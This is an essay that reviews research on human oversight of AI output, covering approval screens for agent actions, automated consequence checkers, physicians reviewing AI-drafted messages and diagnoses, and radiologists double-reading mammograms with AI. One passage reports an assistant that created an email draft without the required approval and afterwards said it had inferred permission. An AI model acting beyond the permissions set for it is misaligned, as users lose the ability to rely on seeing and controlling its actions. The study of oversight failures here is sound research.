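| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 when the same facts were better organised. The log more than doubled the time per decision, while the consequence screen took about five seconds less than the log. Participants also answered more comprehension questions correctly, from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% with the consequence screen.

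Part of the drop in unsafe approvals reflects a general reluctance to approve, since people with the consequence screen also refused more sound requests (14.2%, up from 8.3% with the short description). Signal detection theory can separate this reluctance from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from sound ones. Pooled over participants, sensitivity (the ability to tell them apart) rose from about 1.26 to 1.77, while the criterion (lower means readier to refuse) fell from 0.75 to 0.19. If people with the short description had refused 14.2% of sound requests with no gain in sensitivity, they would still have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. So reluctance explains roughly the fall from 55% to 43%, and better sensitivity explains the rest of the fall, to 24%.

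The short description did surprisingly well for a screen that leaves out the evidence. Its users refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. One likely reason is that half of the requests participants saw were unsafe, so they soon learned to expect trouble. The descriptions may also have contained clues, since two thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative violations, and someone who caught only the local ones would have refused at most a third of the total. A real prompt without such clues would score below 0.60.

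### If only one request in a hundred is unsafe

Suppose 1% of requests are unsafe, and reviewers catch unsafe requests and wrongly object to safe ones at the same rates as in the experiment. Of 10,000 requests, 100 would be unsafe. With the consequence screen, reviewers would approve 24 of those and about 8,500 safe requests, so about 0.3% of approved actions would be unsafe. With the short description, the share would be 0.6%.

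Refusals look much less reliable than approvals. Reviewers with the consequence screen refuse 76 unsafe requests and about 1,400 sound ones, so only about 5% of their refusals are justified. The better screens make approvals safer, but the share of justified refusals is about 5% for all four screens, because correct and mistaken refusals rise almost in proportion.

Per 10,000 actions, the consequence screen would catch 31 more unsafe ones than the short description and block about 580 more sound ones. If the median times are typical, it would also take about 47 more hours of reviewing, or an hour and a half for each additional unsafe action caught. That much time is worth spending to prevent a leak of customer data but not a misplaced calendar entry.

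Reviewers probably wouldn't keep those rates, though. If their objections turn out to be wrong 19 times out of 20, they will learn to object less, and they would then miss more of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

### How much the experiment can support

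The evidence is weakest for the result the consequence screen was built to show, an improvement over the full log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The drop from the short description to the full log is nearly three times as large and much less likely to be due to chance, although they give no interval for it.

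The participants were unpaid volunteers with nothing at stake. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis and call it exploratory. They don't say whether they assigned people to screens at random. With only 20 people per screen, a few careful readers in one group could noticeably shift its results.

The consequence screen also showed no benefit over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, though 30 decisions per screen are too few to be conclusive. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passes through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

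### Who writes the consequence statement

All the statements in the experiment were correct, but in a working system a program has to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built one that records the calls the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a file, the program marks it as derived from everything that went into it, so `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoice rows whatever the file is called. Before each consequential action, the program compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown.

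In a separate test without human reviewers, the program flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It allowed 113 of 120 sound actions. If "unknown" counts as a refusal, the program's approval has a likelihood ratio of about 0.06, compared with 0.28 for people using the best screen. But the test used scripted cases and a complete record of what the agent had done. When parts of the record were missing, the program recognised 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69.

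Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest that the program block clear violations itself and send people the "unknown" cases, stating what evidence is missing. They point out that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers more than no statement would. They haven't tested this, but propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

### Prompts that hide what a command does

Reports from real use show the same gap between a request and its effect. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. In 31 reports, one cause was an approval prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. Some of those commands were long one-liners that few people could read at a glance.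 Others were short but just as unclear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had set the agent to run without asking. We can't estimate from these numbers how often prompts are uninformative in general, because people write reports when something has gone wrong. Someone who approved a clear warning may also be less willing to post about it.

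Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to after the command has run. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The user sees which files the agent has changed, deleted or renamed, and then keeps or discards the changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's permission before an agent can read sensitive files. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their commands noticed and reversed the damage. The changes from the other 3 stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. The machine approver in the previous section improved for a similar reason, once it had a report of what the command had done in a trial run.

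Sometimes the user sees no prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot's email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and afterwards explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but a user with that setting can't assume they have seen every action.

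### Faster checking and false confidence

A better display can also make people more confident in their wrong judgments. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half the answers were wrong. The standard display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence.

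When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the old one.

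Confidence changed more. On a seven-point scale, participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 on average with the old display and 4.8 with the new. For accepted correct answers, the averages were 5.0 with the old display and 4.7 with the new. Low confidence was therefore a useful hint that an approval needed a second look only with the old display. These averages rest on only 11 wrong acceptances per display, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero.

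Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks on the checklist misled participants. They had added the marks by hand, based on the agent's reasoning, so requirements that the agent wrongly counted as met also got check marks. The consequence screen in the four-screen experiment reported what the agent had done and left the reviewer to judge whether it was right. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy better with that screen than with the others, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

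Passing tests can reassure people in the same way. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the agent's code pass a set of checks that, according to their instructions, covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Explanations written by an AI seem to carry a similar risk. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares passages retrieved from the source documents with explanations written by a language model as aids for checking an AI's answers. Both made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy, but people with the explanations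 were worse at detecting errors. A model's explanation is more likely to support a wrong answer than a source passage is, since the passage can contradict it.

Clear wording doesn't determine how people respond, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group first wrote general rules for the assistant, mostly telling it to ask before acting. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions it asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules, although both groups read the same plain-language descriptions. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the rule-writers saw only the requests their own rules sent to them, and the researcher added some rule-writers after random assignment had ended. Still, the rule-writers let the assistant overstep more often and felt no less in control.

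## Doctors reviewing AI advice that contains planted errors

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply to a patient's message, and a physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and approves it by sending it. The physician seems better placed to review the draft than a programmer is to review an opaque command, because the physician can read the patient's message and has the training to judge the reply. Researchers plant errors in some drafts to measure how many bad ones physicians still approve.

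### Four bad drafts among eighteen

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained planted errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts missed emergencies. One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

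Each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, epocrates reports. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Just one physician corrected all four. Only five caught the error involving the child's ketoacidosis, which was among those missed most often, so the danger to the patient doesn't seem to have made an error easier to spot. A misspelled drug name is visible in the draft, but advice about a stomach bug reads well unless the physician has thought about the child's symptoms independently.

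Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each bad draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft but sent it with the error. Among those who edited a given bad draft, between 38% and 64% fixed the error, so a hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would be badly misled.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one error, so at least 14 both sent an error and judged the drafts safe.

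Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, physicians would catch a smaller share of errors in a real inbox with fewer of them. But this was a simulation with fictitious patients, and a physician who knows the family might think harder about a sick child. The study is good evidence that physicians often miss such errors, but 20 participants are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

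### Training in AI, and wrong advice anyway

Physicians who have learned how these models fail might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half of the physicians got recommendations without planted errors. For the other half, three of the six recommendations contained a deliberate error.

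In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians named up to three likely diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then picked one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored each part. Physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

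These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group given flawed advice got the same sound advice as the other group on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three cases, where the final-diagnosis score must have been about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest can't have been misled by advice they didn't open, so the loss was probably even larger among those who did.

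Doctors in the trial still often made mistakes after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, a colleague's mistaken note would have misled the physicians just as much, and the result isn't evidence that physicians are especially prone to trusting machines. The trial can't settle this because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of physicians the same wrong recommendations, telling the first group that ChatGPT wrote them and the second that a colleague did. If the first group followed the recommendations more often, automation bias would be the better explanation.

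A group that received no advice would also help. The physicians who scored 84.9% had good advice, so part of the gap may exist because that advice raised their scores. Without a no-advice group, we can't tell whether the flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than working alone.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared the labels by giving physicians X-ray images with advice written entirely by people, some of it presented as coming from an AI. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate regardless of its supposed source. That favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. It doesn't fully settle the question, because changing a label doesn't reproduce the length and fluency of a chatbot's writing, and people have been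 more tolerant of machines than of other people in some experiments and less tolerant in others.

Physicians can also make the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without seeing its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed simulated patients while an AI followed the conversation. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians gave the same one in 56.9% of cases if they could see it and in 40.4% if they couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If these figures are taken at face value, about 70% of the agreement with wrong diagnoses would have happened even if physicians hadn't seen them, presumably because some cases are misleading to both doctors and software.

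A physician's approval of a wrong diagnosis is equally misleading whether the cause was deference to the AI, ordinary suggestibility or a confusing case. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Warning physicians about AI may reduce deference, but it does not help with cases they would have misdiagnosed on their own.

### Asking for the physician's own answer first

A popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think a problem through. It is meant to let the AI's answer inform the reviewer's judgment without replacing it.

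Schlicker and colleagues tested the idea in the heart-sound experiment described earlier, published in November 2026. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

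Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last, and only one participant in eight reported the decline unprompted. Even in the first block, participants scored below the 90% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion. In the other three blocks, accuracy with the AI was below the unaided accuracy of the people who answered first, so on average participants would have done better to ignore the AI.

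Committing to an answer first didn't help. In the last block, people who did so ended up getting 52.1% of recordings right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. There were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong every time in that block, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

The experiment is evidence against a large benefit from answering first, but it does not establish that answering first does harm. The researchers had predicted that people who answered first would be better at detecting and overriding wrong advice. The pattern over the four blocks differed between the groups (p = 0.037), but each group had only 24 people, and their results varied a lot. A standard 95% interval for the gap in the last block, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about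 27 points against it.

Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is a loss of self-confidence. People who answered first became less sure of their first answers during the experiment, even though those answers stayed as accurate as before. Their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have noticed the growing number of disagreements and blamed themselves, which is a reasonable inference for anyone who believes the AI is 96% accurate.

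In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. They can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong answers. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. The decline was much faster than most real failures would be, which should have made it easier to notice.

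The timing of AI advice may matter less when the advice is good. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, gave physicians an AI's opinion either before or after they had formed their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians using the AI didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

A first answer is still worth recording because it can be used as evidence separately from the final approval. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants' first decisions matched the AI's prediction in 89.4% of the cases where the AI was right and 25.6% of those where it was wrong. Independent agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.29 for the AI being wrong, although this estimate is based on a small number of wrong predictions.

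The heart-sound results support the same conclusion. In the last block, unaided accuracy was higher than final accuracy, so the first answers agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than the final ones did. A hospital that kept only the final answer would discard the better evidence. It could instead keep both and send disagreements to another physician, without first asking the original one to reconsider. But someone would have to do every case in full, so the AI would save no time.

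### Warnings that vary with the case

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations without a warning. The others also saw a warning that included ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light for each recommendation.

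The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real but could be quite small.

The rating was the average confidence that three language models had in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was ChatGPT's own model. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange otherwise.

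A statement of an AI's average accuracy can lead physicians to check more or object more readily, but it is the same for every recommendation, so it doesn't help them decide which ones to doubt. A light that turns red more often for wrong advice gives them evidence about each case. In signal detection theory, that evidence can raise reviewers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to distinguish wrong advice from right, whereas a general warning by itself shifts their threshold for objecting.

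An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a physician has time to check 130 thoroughly and catches 80% of the errors in those. With only a general warning, the physician picks the 130 roughly at random, so they include six or seven wrong recommendations, and the physician catches about five. Now suppose a light turns red for 35 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The physician checks those 130 instead and catches 28 errors with the same effort.

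General warnings can still work when people could easily check the advice but don't. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with an AI's help. On the type of sample where the AI misled them, people with no information about its accuracy made errors 29% of the time. The error rate was 20% among those who had read that the AI was 80% correct, and 13% among those who had read, equivalently, that it was 20% wrong. The warning didn't noticeably affect their performance when the AI was right. But these participants could compare the advice with the cells in front of them. Looking more carefully won't help a physician find a rare disease if they don't know that the symptom points to it.

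The physicians' trial doesn't show how much of the 7.6 points came from the lights, because everyone who saw them also saw the accuracy figure. Including a group that saw only the figure would have separated the two effects. The overall gain also doesn't prove that the physicians got better at telling good advice from bad. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a reviewer can raise their average score just by becoming more suspicious, even while rejecting more sound advice. If one recommendation in 50 were wrong, the same suspicion would mostly cause needless objections.

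The lights may also work less well in practice, because researchers planted the errors and the models rating the recommendations might never have made those errors themselves. When a model makes an error on its own, other models trained on similar material may well make the same error and give the bad advice a green light. Physicians might then scrutinise the advice less than if there were no light at all. Green check marks seem to have had a similar effect on the people in the previous section who accepted a web agent's wrong answers. A sensible next trial would use errors that models made unprompted and report what physicians did when the light was wrong.

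### What happened to the sound advice

All four medical experiments above gave physicians both correct and wrong advice. Calculating the likelihood ratio of an approval requires separate results for each kind, and only the heart-sound study comes close to providing them.

| Study | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was sound | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians missed about 67% of errors | No rate of needless corrections | At least 0.67 |
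| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 trial | Averaged with sound cases | 90.5% score for final diagnosis in the error-free group | Unknown |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Participants accepted 42% in the last block | They accepted 79% to 91% in the first block | About 0.5 |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 trial | Averaged with sound cases | Averaged with flawed cases | Unknown |

In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right on nine of ten recordings, and participants got 81.5% right overall. They therefore accepted between 79.4% and 90.5% of the sound advice. The higher figure assumes they always accepted the AI's one wrong answer, so that all their correct answers came from the other nine recordings. The lower figure assumes they always rejected it. In the last block they accepted 41.7% of the wrong advice, which is 0.46 to 0.52 times the first-block rate for sound advice.

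That would make a participant's agreement moderately informative. If the AI had been wrong on 4% of recordings, as its advertised accuracy implied, agreement would lower the chance of an error to about 2%. But the calculation combines two blocks run under different conditions, and by the last block the participants had lost confidence and were hearing sounds that didn't match the pictures.

For the patient messages, the ratio is at least 0.67. It would be 0.83 if the physicians also made needless changes to the medical content of 20% of the sound drafts. Changes to tone shouldn't count, since a physician can make a reply friendlier without doubting its advice.

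Qazi and colleagues' scores also don't show whether physicians approved ChatGPT's recommendations. A physician can reach the right diagnosis without opening the recommendation, or reject it and reach a different wrong diagnosis. Separate scores for cases with sound and flawed recommendations would show how well physicians did on each, but calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing whether they followed the recommendations.

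*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on AI-assisted medical decisions, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but people agreed with it less often than with correct advice in the studies that compared rates of agreement. Experts and more self-confident people were also less likely to follow incorrect advice.

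Acceptance rates for incorrect advice vary widely between groups of reviewers. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a mostly nursing sample accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice but mostly relied on their own judgment. A form that records only whether a nurse clicked "accept" omits any doubts she reported about the recommendation.

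## Radiologists checking an AI's reading of mammograms

Breast screening relied on second opinions long before AI. Outside the United States, programmes generally have two people read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), each deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. This is called double reading. The second reader is unblinded if they see the first reader's result before deciding, and blinded if they don't. An unblinded second reader is much like a person approving a machine's proposal.

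If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a panel makes the final decision. Some services also arbitrate the cases that both readers would recall. Local practice varies a lot. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five British screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, and four of them let the second reader see the first reader's result.

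A second reader who works independently may find a tumour that the first reader missed. One who sees the first reader's result may look less carefully if it is "normal", but can also use the first reader's marks to find something they would have overlooked. An AI can be either the first or the second reader. If it reads first and a radiologist sees the result, the radiologist's agreement is an approval in the sense used so far.

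### Experience protects against some errors

An early experiment had discouraging results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
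|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | At most 1.01 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | At most 0.92 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | At most 0.66 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Anyone who gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the inexperienced group accepted at most 80.2% of the wrong suggestions. They accepted 79.7% of the right ones. The true ratios may be lower, because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category. But the inexperienced group's agreement may have carried no information.

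Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions against applying these percentages to real screening. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. As with the patient messages in the previous section, readers might be more careful when the stakes are real and less careful when errors are rarer.

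Experience made a bigger difference in a study of cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way.

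Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. Two of the radiologists also said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding they doubted. So in a hospital, even an expert who isn't fooled by the AI might approve the follow-up scan.

Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, where the AI marks a spot that the reader can inspect and reject. When the AI misses a tumour, the reader has no mark to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read the mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with an AI's prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions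 influence reader performance on mammography*. Their eyes also settled on fewer spots in those images, and for slightly less time.

The same readers correctly cleared 39% of the AI's false alarms when they read with the AI, up from 21% without it. So these experienced readers could resist a mistaken prompt, but were badly misled when a prompt was missing. The AI was wrong on 28 of only 60 test cases, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Its direction still matters for double reading, because a large part of the second reader's job is to catch what the first reader missed.

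Years of practice may also matter less than whether the radiologist can check the advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast images along with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Wrong estimates cut the early trainees' accuracy in deciding what to do next from 77.3% to 45.3%. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%, although they had far less experience than the experts who were misled in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The advanced trainees could probably tell that the estimates were wrong because the descriptions stated the findings and they knew what those findings meant.

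Radiologists who read a mammogram before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled if they are allowed to change their own. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. The heart-sound study in the previous section also found no benefit from answering first. Independent double reading differs because the first answer stays on record and somebody else settles any disagreement.

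### 1,760 second readings in Strasbourg

Review did carry information in a larger test at a Strasbourg hospital, reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). The test used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI made the first readings and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case and could confirm, dismiss or add marks. Their decision was final, with no arbitration.

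Each second reader saw the AI's first reading for a random half of the cases and a radiologist's for the rest. In an independently chosen random half, the reader was told whether the first reading came from the AI or a radiologist. All the marks were plain boxes, so they didn't reveal the source. Biopsies or two years of normal follow-up established the right answers.

Counting each breast separately, the four second readers made 1,760 decisions:

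| First reading | Total | Second reader kept it | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 (38%) |
| Cancer correctly flagged | 316 | 303 | 13 (4%) |
| Healthy breast correctly cleared | 998 | 943 | 55 (6%) |

Second readers therefore corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings, a detection rate *d* of about 48%. They changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones, so the false objection rate *f* is about 5%. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is 0.522/0.948, or 0.55. Before review, 25% of the first readings were wrong, compared with 16% of those the second readers left unchanged.

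Agreement was more informative when the first reader flagged something (a ratio of 0.53) than when the first reader saw nothing (0.65), which fits the eye-tracking result that misses are harder to catch than false alarms. The type of finding also mattered, with second readers correcting 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

A ratio of this size still leaves many errors in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Sossavi and colleagues approximate ordinary screening with a cancer rate of 0.6%. At that rate, 1.8% of the first reader's flags would be real cancers, compared with 3.3% of the flags that a second reader confirmed. About 1.2 in 1,000 breasts that the first reader cleared would contain a cancer, falling to 0.8 in 1,000 if the second reader agreed.

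### More corrections, lower accuracy

These figures pool first readings by the AI and by radiologists, but second readers treated the two differently. Among first readings that were both right or both wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers correcting the AI's false alarms. With an odds ratio of 2, if second readers overturned a third of the radiologists' wrong readings, they would overturn half of the AI's, which is 1.5 times as often.

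Yet the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%. Both results can hold because the AI made more mistakes for the second readers to fix. By itself, it flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, while the radiologists flagged 15.5% on average. Review lowered the AI's share to 20.5% and raised the radiologists' to 16.4%, so more false alarms remained when the AI read first.

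The final decisions also found fewer cancers when the AI read first (85.2%) than when a radiologist did (90.7%). Second readers dismissed 13 correctly flagged cancers, all of them flagged by the AI. If the cancers were split about evenly between the two arrangements, keeping those 13 flags would have raised the AI-first figure to about 92%, slightly above the radiologist-first figure.

Six of the 13 dismissals happened when the second reader didn't know the source, so distrust of machines can't fully explain them all. The tumours were mostly small or subtle. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's many false alarms may have worn readers down, or that badly sized boxes failed to draw attention to the right spot.

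### Telling the reviewer where the first reading came from

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reading and in 13.6% when they didn't. These are percentages of all cases, including those with nothing to correct, so they aren't detection rates. The paper's abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the AI had read first, but its results section attributes it to knowing whether the first reader was an AI or a human.

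All four second readers had received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and disclosure could have helped by telling them when to apply it. Disclosure did raise the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%, so the extra objections did more good than harm. But as with the warnings to physicians in the previous section, the gain could have come simply from objecting more often, since a quarter of the first readings were wrong.

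The high cancer rate is one reason not to expect the same numbers in a clinic. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of examinations in a test set where half the women had cancer. Radiologists had flagged only 34% of the same examinations in the original screening. People also tend to find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. The Strasbourg readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Most screening programmes provide them, and they would probably have prevented some false alarms.

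Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the AI's specificity (the share of healthy breasts it cleared) as 79.5%, but the results show that this was the figure after human review, and the AI's own specificity was 71.5%. In the table of 1,760 readings, 74.7% of first readings are correct, which is close to the AI's own accuracy of 74.0%. But about half of the first readings should have come from radiologists, who averaged 84.5%, so an even mix would give about 79%.

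As a rough cross-check, the accuracy before and after review and the published rates of agreement (80.3% with the AI, 92.8% with radiologists) imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.54 for agreement with the AI and 0.78 for agreement with a radiologist. They also imply about 150 corrections in total, whereas the table gives 213, so the figures do conflict. But both calculations give a ratio of a little over one half for the AI, which makes it unlikely that the second readers were approving its readings without checking them.

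The paper lists Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI, among its authors' affiliations. This is less worrying because the paper did not find that the product improved screening.

### When the AI reads independently

Screening programmes are also testing AI as an independent reader, which moves the human check to arbitration. This saves reading time but produces more disagreements. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms. Human screening reads fell by 46% and arbitration reads rose by 60%.

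In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 British readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases. The records covered 45,602 women from two London centres. The share of cases needing arbitration rose from 7.6% with two human readers to 11.6% with one human and the AI. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall.

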